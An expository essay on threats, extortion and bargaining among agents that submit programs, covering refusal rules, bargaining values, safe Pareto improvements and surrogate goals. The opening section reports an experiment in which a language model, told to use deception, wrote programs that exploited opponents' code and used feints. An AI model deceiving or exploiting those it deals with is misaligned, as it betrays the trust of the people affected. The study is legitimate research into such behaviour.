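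Language models can write such programs too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand them. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models made more errors on strategies that involve chance.

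Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs for two games: the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses two when the other player takes one. Each pairing played ten matches in a row, and before each match after the first, the model could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. They repeated every pairing ten times.

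The model received one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Those written under the deceptive instruction tried most often to exploit a weakness in the opponent's code, and only they often used feints, which are meant mainly to mislead. Programs written under the cooperative instruction mostly defended against the opponent's tactics and sometimes copied them.

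The deceptive programs didn't do much better than their opponents. Programs written under each of the three instructions generally earned the most against the cooperative programs, which lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

Punishment also appeared, as tit for tat. In the repeated dilemma, the model's programs became simpler over time because simple variants of this strategy were nearly optimal and hard to exploit. The programs read the opponent's code most often in the first match and much less afterwards, as they came to rely on the history of moves. Over ten rounds, a program can punish what the opponent has done, so it has less need to inspect what the opponent would do. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about threats in a game played once, where a program can detect a refusal only by reading the code.

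Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which of the three kinds would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point. In the repeated dilemma, a population of cooperative programs and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, and the starting shares determined which prevailed.

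## Programs that refuse to reward threats

In the attack game, a demanding program gets 3 from a program that gives in and −2 from one that defects. If player 1 knew that player 2's program would defect against the demand, player 1 would do better to submit a cooperative program and get 2. Nobody would then have a reason to threaten a program that never rewards threats.

### Refusing every threat

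DUPOC already refuses, since it defects against the demanding program even though that program then attacks. If player 1 foresees this and cooperates, player 2 gets 2 instead of the −1 it would get by giving in. If player 1 makes the demand anyway, player 2 gets −3.

Whether refusing is better than yielding depends on how often the other side adapts to the refusal. Suppose that a share x of possible opponents predict player 2's program and submit the best reply to it, while the rest make the demand regardless. If player 2 yields, it gets −1 against both groups. If it refuses, it averages 2x − 3(1 − x), which is better than −1 if x is above 40 percent. If player 2 could get no better than mutual defection without the threat, refusing averages −3(1 − x), which is better than −1 only if x is above two thirds.

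In a program game, player 2 can't reconsider after seeing player 1's demand. An agent that decides after seeing a threat needs another reason to refuse. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates one with a coin toss. On tails, an agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid $100 on heads. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the result. Refusing a threat is similar, because a policy of refusing can stop threats from being made, although refusing leaves the agent worse off once a threat exists.

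The same reasoning can justify extortion by the player who refuses. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky 2016) describes a game in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the proposer simply predicts the responder's policy and makes whichever offer is then best for itself, the responder does best by rejecting everything below $9, and the proposer offers $9.

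*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds that neither the threatener nor the victim obviously wins, even when each can read the other's source code. The threatener might foresee that the victim will refuse and abandon the threat, but the victim might equally foresee that the threatener will follow through, and give in.

### Refusing just often enough

Outright refusal also forfeits large gains when two players honestly disagree about what is fair. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4.99, thinking it fair. Yudkowsky therefore suggests accepting low offers with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would.

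If the proposer offers $4, keeping $6, and the responder accepts 83 percent of the time, just under five sixths, the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5, but most of the money is still paid out on average. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later version of the rule, which adds that a low offer could be an honest mistake and so doesn't warrant destroying everything the proposer hoped to gain.

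Yudkowsky compares the rule with experiments in which people played the game:

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People also make low offers unprofitable, but they reject the lowest ones much more often than the rule requires. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were more lenient towards offers of $4, which 92 percent of them accepted. A proposer facing only such people would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering half, so their leniency would make the lower offer more profitable.

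In the attack game, suppose that player 2 complies with the demand with probability c and otherwise defects. Player 1 gets 3 from compliance and −2 from attacking after a refusal, for an average of

3c − 2(1 − c) = 5c − 2.

If player 1 could otherwise have gotten the 2 from mutual cooperation, the demand gains it nothing as long as c is below 80 percent. If the alternative was the 0 from mutual defection, c has to be below 40 percent.

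If player 2 complies with probability c, its average payoff against a player who makes the demand regardless is 2c − 3. That is about −1.4 when c is just under 0.8 and about −2.2 when c is just under 0.4. Always refusing gives −3, and always complying gives −1.

Before submitting a program, player 2 has to choose at random between one that yields and one that refuses. If the program itself made the random choice, a proof-based demanding program would find no proof that player 2's program was certain to cooperate, and would attack every time. A demanding program that runs a single simulation would sometimes attack when player 2 complies and sometimes fail to attack when player 2 refuses. This hurts player 1 more, so refusing about 14 percent of the time would be enough to remove the gain over mutual cooperation, if the program's random stops are rare.

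The permitted rate of compliance also depends on what the attack costs the attacker:

| Attacker's payoff against a refusal | Comply less than this if the alternative was 2 | Comply less than this if the alternative was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | never comply |
| −2 | 80% | 40% |
| −20 | 96% | 87% |

A few refusals are enough to make a demand unprofitable if the threatener would lose a lot by attacking. But if it would lose nothing by attacking and would have received 0 without making the threat, it gains from any compliance, so the rule requires the program to always refuse.

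This calculation leaves out the harm to the victim, so following the rule can be very expensive. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. Bob has to pay less than one time in three to leave her no gain. If Alice makes the threat regardless, Bob then loses about $7,000 on average.

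A rule that only just removes the gain from demanding also fails if some other players yield more readily. Suppose that most players comply 79 percent of the time, so a demand averages 1.95 against them, and that player 1 can't tell in advance who will always yield. Demanding beats mutual cooperation once the share of players who always yield passes about 5 percent. If the others complied 60 percent of the time, that threshold would be 50 percent. Yudkowsky suggests that people's harsh treatment of low offers may make sense because it has to make up for others who accept them readily.

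### The baseline and the fair share

To apply the rule, player 2 needs to know what player 1 would have received without the threat. If player 2 assumes 2 and complies 79 percent of the time, but the players would otherwise have defected, player 1 gains 1.95 by making the demand. If player 2 assumes 0 when the correct figure is 2, player 2 refuses far more often than deterrence requires.

The baseline includes the demander's other opportunities, as Yudkowsky points out in an earlier account of the idea, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Buying half as much from a seller who overcharges doesn't punish the seller if another customer will buy the other half at the same price. Similarly, if player 1 can turn to another victim after a refusal, player 2 has to refuse more often to remove player 1's gain.

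The experiments suggest that people consider what else the proposer could have offered. When the experimenters prevented proposers from offering more than $2, responders accepted $2 much more often than when the proposer could have offered half.

The rule also takes a fair outcome as given. In the attack game, symmetry suggests 2 each, but most disputes are less symmetric, and payoffs have no common scale. Multiplying all of player 1's payoffs by ten leaves player 1's preferences unchanged but changes which outcomes look equal. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* therefore assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and considers only how an agent should use it. It proposes that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share.

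*Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a formal procedure. Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which they don't consider themselves exploited. The procedure picks an outcome in both sets such that no other outcome in both sets would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

One of its examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give them 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point a player falls short of 1.1, that player wants the other to fall 0.1 points short of 0.8. Solving the two conditions together gives each player about 0.77. Because they disagree about what is fair, each loses almost a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, but they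 avoid mutual defection and neither rewards the other's claim to a larger payoff.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post proposed removing the small deduction in his rule and giving each player exactly what the other considers that player's fair share, which would leave both better off. Another commenter objected that a player would then lose nothing by assigning the other a smaller share, so even a slight taste for hurting others could lead to very unequal results. The deduction gives players a reason not to assign smaller shares.

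### Bargaining solutions that reward threats

Bargaining theory has several definitions of a fair division, but some of the best-known ones reward threats. In John Nash's variable-threat solution, each player first names the action they will take if talks fail. The two actions determine a fallback outcome, and the players then divide the gains from agreeing instead. Because the players know this when they choose their threats, each looks for a fallback that strengthens their own position. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman's extension of this solution to any number of players, in which the key axiom is a condition called "balanced threats".

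The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, applies when players can pay each other. As *Periodic Strategies II* (2020) explains, it splits a game into a cooperative part, in which both players want the highest total payoff, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For player 1, the value is

½ max(u₁ + u₂) + the minimax value of ½(u₁ − u₂).

A side payment then gives each player their value. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes that in a symmetric game the competitive part is worth zero, so the players split the total equally. In the attack game, each gets 2.

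The result changes if only player 1 can attack. Player 1's best move in the competitive part is then to attack, which leaves player 1 with −2 and player 2 with −3. Mutual cooperation is worth 4 in total, nine points more than this fallback. If they split the nine points equally, player 1 ends up with 2.5 and player 2 with 1.5. Player 2 in effect gives up half a point to avoid being attacked.

The size of the payment depends on how much more the attack hurts the target than the attacker. If the attack left player 2 with −100 instead of −3, the CoCo value would be 51 for player 1 and −47 for player 2. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, illustrates the general pattern with a weapon that costs nothing to use and that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid. Such a weapon is worth $500 to its owner. Players who bargain by the CoCo value therefore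 have a reason to invent ever nastier weapons, even if nobody uses them.

*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) applies a version of the CoCo value to games that move from one state to another. A player who can steer the game towards valuable states has a less visible form of leverage, and may receive a larger share even if no group of players can threaten the rest over the game as a whole.

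Appel traces the CoCo value's weakness to one of its axioms, which says that having more actions never lowers a player's share. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the car does have a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably expect the driver to swerve some of the time, which would lower the driver's share. The axiom rules this out, so it treats a player who chooses to attack like one who had no other option.

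Appel's first remedy was to require the fallback, which the players use if talks fail, to be an equilibrium, so that each player's action is the best reply to the other's. In the attack game, the only such fallback is mutual defection, and an equal split of the gains gives each player 2, regardless of which player can attack. But many games have several equilibria, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to groups of players.

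A commenter also questioned the reasoning behind the remedy, since a player who can choose any policy might choose a threatening fallback to get a better bargain. Appel argues that such a player would regret the choice if talks sometimes failed.

### The ROSE value

In 2022, Appel proposed an alternative that does not rely on a threatening fallback. In the simplest case, Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. If Bob pursued only his own interest, he would get $41. Another action would produce a larger total, so Alice offers to pay him enough to end up with $41.01 if he takes it, and she keeps the rest. Bob's ability to hurt Alice doesn't affect her offer.

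Appel proved that in this case no other solution satisfies five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what they can secure alone.
- The outcome wastes no value.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
- Bob never loses by gaining an action.
- Giving players buttons that merely destroy payoffs changes nothing.

When both players can act, the ROSE value averages what they would get if each had an equal chance of moving first. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". If player 1 moves first, the reasoning runs as follows:

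1. Player 1 chooses an action, expecting player 2 to respond selfishly.
2. Player 1 offers player 2 just enough to maximise the total payoff instead, and keeps the remainder. Let S₁ be the most that player 1 can keep in this way.
3. Player 2 proposes that both play the outcome with the highest total of all, M. Player 1 still gets S₁, and player 2 keeps M − S₁.

In symbols,

S₁ = max over s₁ of [max over s₂ of (u₁ + u₂) − max over s₂ of u₂],

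and player 1's ROSE value is ½S₁ + ½(M − S₂), where S₂ is the corresponding amount for player 2.

In the plain dilemma, player 1 does best to open with defection. If player 2 replied selfishly, it would defect and get 0. If it cooperates instead, the payoffs are 3 and −1, so player 1 transfers one point to player 2 and keeps 2. If player 1 opened with cooperation, player 2 could get 3 by defecting, and since the total is at most 4, player 1 would be left with only 1. S₁ and S₂ are therefore both 2, M is 4, and each player's ROSE value is 2.

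Now suppose that only player 1 can attack. Opening with an attack lowers the total to −5 and player 2's best payoff to −3, which leaves player 1 with the difference, −2. Player 1 would still rather open with defection, so the ROSE value stays at 2 each. If the attack left player 2 with −100 instead, the total would also fall by another 97 points, so player 1 would still get −2.

Appel proved a general version of this result. Suppose every player gains buttons that destroy fixed amounts of the others' payoffs, and can press them alongside any ordinary action without lowering their own payoff. Nobody's ROSE value changes, because pressing a button lowers the total payoff and the victim's selfish payoff by the same amount, so the surplus that the first player can extract stays the same.

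The proof relies on the button doing the same damage whatever the victim does, but the damage from a conditional threat depends on the victim's action, as Appel acknowledged. Suppose player 1's new action is to defect if player 2 cooperates and attack if player 2 defects, as the demanding program does. Player 2's best selfish reply is now to cooperate and accept −1. Player 1 gets 3 without having to attack, so S₁ rises from 2 to 3 and the ROSE values become 2.5 and 1.5.

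| Action that only player 1 has | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Attack, leaving player 2 with −3 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Attack, leaving player 2 with −100 | 51, −47 | 2, 2 |
| Attack only if player 2 defects, leaving player 2 with −3 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Attack only if player 2 defects, leaving player 2 with −100 | 4, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 |

The ROSE value still limits what a player can gain from a conditional threat. Making the attack more harmful doesn't raise player 1's share, because player 2 already prefers to comply. The payment depends on what player 1 gains from compliance, and player 1 can never get more than the highest payoff available without side payments. But programs that read each other can make conditional threats, so the ROSE value resists threats least in program games. A later comment in the discussion reported a candidate that provably avoids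 the problem, though much of the work remained to be done.

### Telling a threat from an offer

Conditional threats are hard to exclude because many ordinary offers have the same form. A reader of Appel's proposal gave the example of a baker, Bob, who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Bob gains nothing either way, so by the ROSE value Alice should pay him one cent, which is too little for an honest baker to make a living.

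The reader suggested that Alice and Bob make their bargain before Bob bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice could commit to paying $1.01, as long as the bread is worth that much to her. If there is only a 50 percent chance that she will want the bread, she could commit to paying $1.01 regardless, or $2.02 only if she wants it. Either arrangement gives Bob a reason to bake. But a program must read what happened before the final offer, "pay me or I throw the bread away", as well as the offer itself, to distinguish Bob recovering his costs from Bob extorting Alice.

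Another reader described a homeowner who would defend their gold against a burglar. The defence makes stealing worse for the burglar, so formally it is a conditional threat. The reader didn't want a bargaining rule under which the burglar would resist that threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a default, such as what each side would do if it maximised its own payoff. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to leave the victim worse off. The essay calls this notion vague and gives a case that the notion misclassifies. If an egoist would by default ignore a stranger in an emergency, a law that punishes people for not helping counts as extortion, even though most people benefit from it.

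A program could use a narrower test, which checks whether the other program's response to a refusal is its owner's best reply. The demanding program fails this test because it attacks a defector and gets −2, when it could defect and get 0. DUPOC passes because it defects against a defector, which is the best reply. But the homeowner also fails if fighting the burglar would be worse for him than losing the gold.

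A program can't reliably detect threats by looking for instructions to harm someone, because a threat can consist entirely of a reward. In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) analyse an extorter who demands a fee from one player and makes a binding commitment to reward a second player for an action that would hurt the first if the fee isn't paid. If the first player pays, the game goes ahead unchanged apart from the fee. If not, the reward shifts the game to a new equilibrium that is worse for the first player.

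In the attack game, an outsider could threaten to give player 2 three points for attacking unless player 1 pays a fee. Normally both players defect and get 0. With the reward, player 2 gets 1 by attacking a defector, because it loses two points by attacking and receives three from the outsider. Player 1 would then get −3, so it would rather pay any fee below 3. If player 1 pays, the outsider never has to hand over the reward.

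Ramírez and colleagues focus on games with a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so that the victim can predict what will happen after paying or refusing. The attack game without programs meets this condition. The extorter must also be bound to pay the reward after a refusal, since paying it at that point brings the extorter no benefit. The best-reply test would therefore detect this scheme, even though the outsider's commitment contains no instruction to harm player 1 directly.

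The test also classifies programs that refuse threats as making threats themselves. When player 2's program defects against the demanding program, player 2 gets −3 instead of the −1 it could have had by complying. Player 1 could describe this as a threat by player 2 to make both sides worse off unless player 1 drops the demand. Telling the two sides apart requires deciding who departed from the default first, and that depends on the disputed baseline.

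### Why equilibrium cannot justify refusal

Refusing and yielding can both be part of a program equilibrium. Two copies of DUPOC form one in the attack game, and so do the demanding program and a program that always cooperates. An equilibrium only requires that each program be a best reply to the other, which doesn't determine which pair of programs player 2 should aim for.

Both players lose two points by standing firm, so comparing their losses doesn't settle the matter either. Player 1 loses two points by attacking instead of defecting once player 2 has refused, and player 2 loses two points by refusing instead of complying once player 1 has made the demand.

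Equilibrium also doesn't require Yudkowsky's rule of partial compliance. If player 1 is certain to make the demand, player 2 does better by always complying, with a payoff of −1 instead of about −1.4. If player 1 is certain not to make it, the rule never applies. The rule matters only if player 1 chooses a program in response to player 2's policy.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues against policies that reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. Its main objection is that a player who adopts such a policy expects the other side to respond to it, but has deliberately avoided responding to the other side's policy. The other side may reason the same way and make an unconditional demand. If both are updateless, they are again playing Chicken. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that the result then depends on the beliefs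 the agents started with.

Greater intelligence might not remove the difficulty. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares it to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one's skill improves. More capable agents may get better at coordinating, but also at winning a larger share.

Yudkowsky's reply depends on where the other program came from. A farmer should accept whatever grain a field yields, however little, because the field wasn't designed to exploit anyone. But if somebody designed a robot to reject every offer below $9, Yudkowsky recommends offering it $9 at most 55 percent of the time, so that it averages less than $5. If players always gave in to such robots, their opponents would turn themselves into robots. Yudkowsky calls a program equilibrium of that kind unstable, although it is stable in Nash's sense, since neither player gains by changing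 only their own program. The instability arises earlier, when players decide what kind of program to become. A program's source code may not show whether somebody wrote it to exploit others, so the recommendation also relies on information from outside the program game. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a formal solution from more basic principles.

Other considerations may favour refusal but don't guarantee it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* predicts that fair demands will be safer than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats measures against extortion as a public good, which each potential victim would prefer others to provide. Agents that don't know whether they will make or receive threats have a common interest in discouraging them, because threats destroy value overall. An agent that is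 confident it will make threats and never receive them does not share that interest.

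## Limiting the damage when demands clash

When two demanding programs meet in the attack game, both attack and each player gets −4. The players could prevent this by agreeing on a fair division, but often they can't. They may still be able to agree on a less destructive outcome for when their demands clash.

### The same bargaining with less at stake

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, studied players who hand a game over to representatives. The players trust their representatives' judgment but can't predict what they will do, or even put probabilities on it. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives reach when their instructions are to play game G. A different game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

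u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty.

Here u is the players' own payoff, even if G′ gives the representatives a different objective. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on predicting how the representatives would have played G.

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country without an army gets −5 if the other has one, so raising an army strictly dominates not raising one. By default both countries arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a war that gives each −3.

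The improvement is for both parliaments to tell their representatives not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | What the representatives count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

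The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. Each country then gets what it would have gotten anyway, except that a war becomes a harmless dispute worth 1 to each. Neither country has to say how likely the war was or who deserves the desert.

The last column is essential. If the representatives counted the unarmed clash at its true value of 1, demanding would yield 1 rather than 0 when the other side demanded, and 2 rather than 1 when the other side showed restraint. Both would always demand, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and received 2 would be worse off, so the change would no longer be safe.

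Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that removing strictly dominated actions doesn't change how the representatives play, and that the representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one becomes the other by renaming actions and rescaling each player's payoffs. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that kept its army could invade an unarmed neighbour. Programs that read each other can do this, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that safe Pareto improvements can be program equilibria. Finding a safe Pareto improvement can be hard, however, because deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete under these assumptions.

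### Repairing the clash in the attack game

In the attack game, both players can add a clause to their programs: *if both of us would attack because our demands clash, and your program also contains this clause, defect instead*. If two demanding programs both have the clause, each gets 0 instead of −4. A demanding program with the clause still gets 3 from a yielding one, and it still attacks a program that refuses its demand and lacks the clause.

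If each player demands a quarter of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium when they choose between demanding and yielding, both demand in one game out of 16 on average. The clause saves each of them 4 points in that game, which raises the average payoff from 1.25 to 1.5.

But this assumes that players demand as often as before. A player who knows that a clash gives 0 gets 3 by demanding from a program that yields and 0 by demanding from one that also demands. Yielding gives 2 and −1 in the same cases, so demanding is always one point better. The clause turns the choice back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players demand and get 0, less than the 1.25 they averaged when clashes were dangerous.

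Reducing the damage from a clash only partly can do even more harm. If a clash gives each player a payoff of −k, with k at least 1, each player demands with probability 1/k in the random equilibrium, so lowering k makes demands more likely.

| Payoff from a clash | Average if players still demand a quarter of the time | How often players demand once they adjust | Average after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
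| −4 | 1.25 | 25% | 1.25 |
| −2 | 1.38 | 50% | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1.44 | 100% | −1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 100% | 0 |

Whoever decides on the demand must therefore decide as if a clash would still do its full damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this by giving the representatives a false payoff for the clash. In the attack game, each player could likewise let a program that counts a clash as −4 choose between yielding and demanding, and apply the clause only after that choice.

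*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires a player to make the same demand as if the other side had not taken part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demand as if the player had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. A player who demands 60 percent of a resource from everyone, with or without the clause, satisfies the first condition. That player still violates the second if they would have demanded only 50 percent knowing that the other side would not take part.

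Programs that read each other can check the first condition, because it concerns how a program responds to different opponents. The second condition concerns why the player chose that program, which the code may not show. The second condition fails in the table above, where players demand more because they expect the clause to protect them. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which condition the other side would insist on.

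### Threats aimed at something worthless

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to one-sided threats. The target's agent adopts a new goal that its owner doesn't care about, and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against the owner's real interests. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. The term comes from Baumann's (2017) blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the new goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attacks away from the real target.

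For example, an owner could make an agent care about preventing other people from burning their own money. Suppose player 2's program complies with player 1's demand 60 percent of the time, and player 1 attacks when it refuses. Player 1 averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and player 2 averages −1.8. Now suppose player 1 instead threatens to defect and burn 1.9 points of its own money. If player 2's program complies just as often, player 1 averages 1.04, slightly more than before. Player 2 averages −0.6, because after a refusal both players defect and player 1 burns its own money, which doesn't harm player 2.

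Player 2's program gives in as often as before, so a surrogate goal does not protect against extortion. It only reduces the harm from threats that fail.

Player 1 will switch to the surrogate threat only if it expects player 2's program to comply often enough, which in this example means at least about 59 percent of the time. Player 2 could allow for more doubt by responding in the same way to a threat to burn fewer points. If player 1 had to burn only 1 point, it would gain from switching as long as compliance stayed above 50 percent. But if compliance stayed at 60 percent, player 1 would then average 1.4 points from threatening, so threats would become more attractive.

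Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, calls the requirement that a surrogate goal leave the threatener's incentives unchanged "threatener-neutrality". This requirement is hard to meet when the threatener has private information about how carrying out a threat would harm its own interests. Doing so might damage its reputation or provoke third parties, and perhaps only the threatener knows how serious these effects would be, or whether they would be smaller for a surrogate threat. A target that makes surrogate threats less attractive to the threatener than real ones will still face real threats, and one that makes them more attractive will invite more threats.

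DiGiovanni points out that an agent only needs a "concession-equivalent" policy, not a broad change in its preferences. Such a policy makes it as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one that is slightly worse for the threatener. How boldly the agent bargains can also depend on the order of decisions. If it adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to bargain, it still has something to lose, by its own values, when a threat is carried out. If its owner instead fixes the bargaining policy first, knowing that the agent will adopt a surrogate goal later, the owner has a reason to be bolder because the later threats won't target anything the owner cares about.

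Researchers have begun to test whether language models can follow such a policy. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making an agent treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, worked about as well as a three-step procedure that guides the model through its response. The tests examined the target's behaviour, not whether a threatener would believe in it and redirect its threats.

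### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players coordinate on a new game before their representatives play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether players who submit programs separately would each choose to include a safe Pareto improvement. Each player has probabilistic beliefs about the other's program, which may be wrong, and picks the best response to them. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a subjective equilibrium. Both players can make the maximum demand in such an equilibrium if each is confident that the other will yield.

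A renegotiation program contains a default program, which makes the player's ordinary demand, and a rule that assigns to each bad outcome a replacement at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, run the default program against it.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both rules name the same replacement for that outcome, play the owner's part in it.
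4. If they don't, play what the default program would have played.

If both defaults are the demanding program, step 2 gives mutual attack, and if both rules replace that with mutual defection, each player gets 0. Step 2 compares only the defaults, so a renegotiation program can't raise its demand in response to the other side's willingness to renegotiate.

The argument that each player has a reason to add such a rule compares the player's program with and without it. If the programs renegotiate, the result is at least as good for both players as the default outcome. If they don't, the player's program acts as its default would have, so adding the rule could hurt the player only if the other program punished its presence. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that, if renegotiation fails, the other program will treat them as it would have treated their default. Under that assumption,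 adding the rule never lowers a player's expected payoff. They also assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

The assumption is plausible for programs that respond to behaviour, since they gain nothing by punishing a harmless clause. But it fails for a text-matching program that yields only to an exact copy of the demanding program and attacks everything else. Against such a program, Player 1 would get 3 without the clause but −4 with it, because adding the clause would lead both programs to attack.

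The argument also takes the default as given. It shows that a player who is going to submit the demanding program should add the clause, but not that the player would choose that program if renegotiation were impossible.

### Agreeing on which improvement to use

Players may disagree about which replacement to use, just as they disagreed about the original division. Player 1 might want to replace mutual attack with the outcome that gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of −1, while player 2 wants those payoffs reversed. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the problem of selecting a safe Pareto improvement.

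DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce the damage from clashing demands by letting each program name a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the one the clash would produce. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap that neither player can improve on without hurting the other. The players need not disagree about which rule to use, because they can get any result under any rule by adjusting their sets.

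Each program can also adjust its set of outcomes to how the other program chooses its own. Otherwise, a player who adds a modest outcome in case the opponent is stubborn might get that outcome even when the opponent would have accepted one that was better for the player.

The guarantee uses a payoff called the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the least they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the attack game, player 1's worst efficient outcome gives −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and player 2's worst is the reverse. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore −1 for each player, the payoff each would get by giving in completely.

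After a clash, player 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly −1 and player 1 at least −1. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome that both players add is the one that gives each of them −1. With a shared coin, the programs can produce that outcome by attacking together a quarter of the time and defecting together otherwise.

Player 1 risks little by adding these outcomes. None of them gives player 2 more than the −1 it would get by yielding, so player 2 has no reason to respond by withdrawing an outcome that player 1 prefers. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players are certain of this. They also require that if the overlap gains outcomes at least as good for both players as the rule's original choice, the rule's new choice is at least as good for both. Under these conditions, a player never lowers its expected payoff by replacing a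 program with its extended version. If both players do this, each gets at least the Pareto meet minimum, whatever they originally demanded.

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the result to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, programs of this kind avoid annihilation. Macé and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness reaches the same minimum when everyone uses it, but that he did not prove each agent has its own reason to adopt it.

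### Why the guarantee stops there

Offering to also accept mutual defection can weaken a player's bargaining position, even though both players would rather have 0 than −1 after a clash.

Suppose player 1 believes that 80 percent of possible opponents would accept −1 after a clash and let player 1 have 3. The other 20 percent hold out, and both sides get −1. Player 1 then averages 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Now suppose that player 1 also offers mutual defection, which gives both sides 0, to anyone who holds out. Player 1 gets 0 instead of −1 against the stubborn 20 percent, which raises its average by 0.2. But opponents who used to accept −1 can now get 0 by holding out, and player 1 loses 3 points against each one who does. If more than one in twelve of these accommodating opponents switch, player 1 loses more from the offer than it gains. If all of them switch, its average falls from 2.2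 to 0.

A player with such beliefs won't offer mutual defection. If player 2 has the same beliefs about player 1, both hold out, and each gets −1. Their beliefs are wrong, but a subjective equilibrium allows that.

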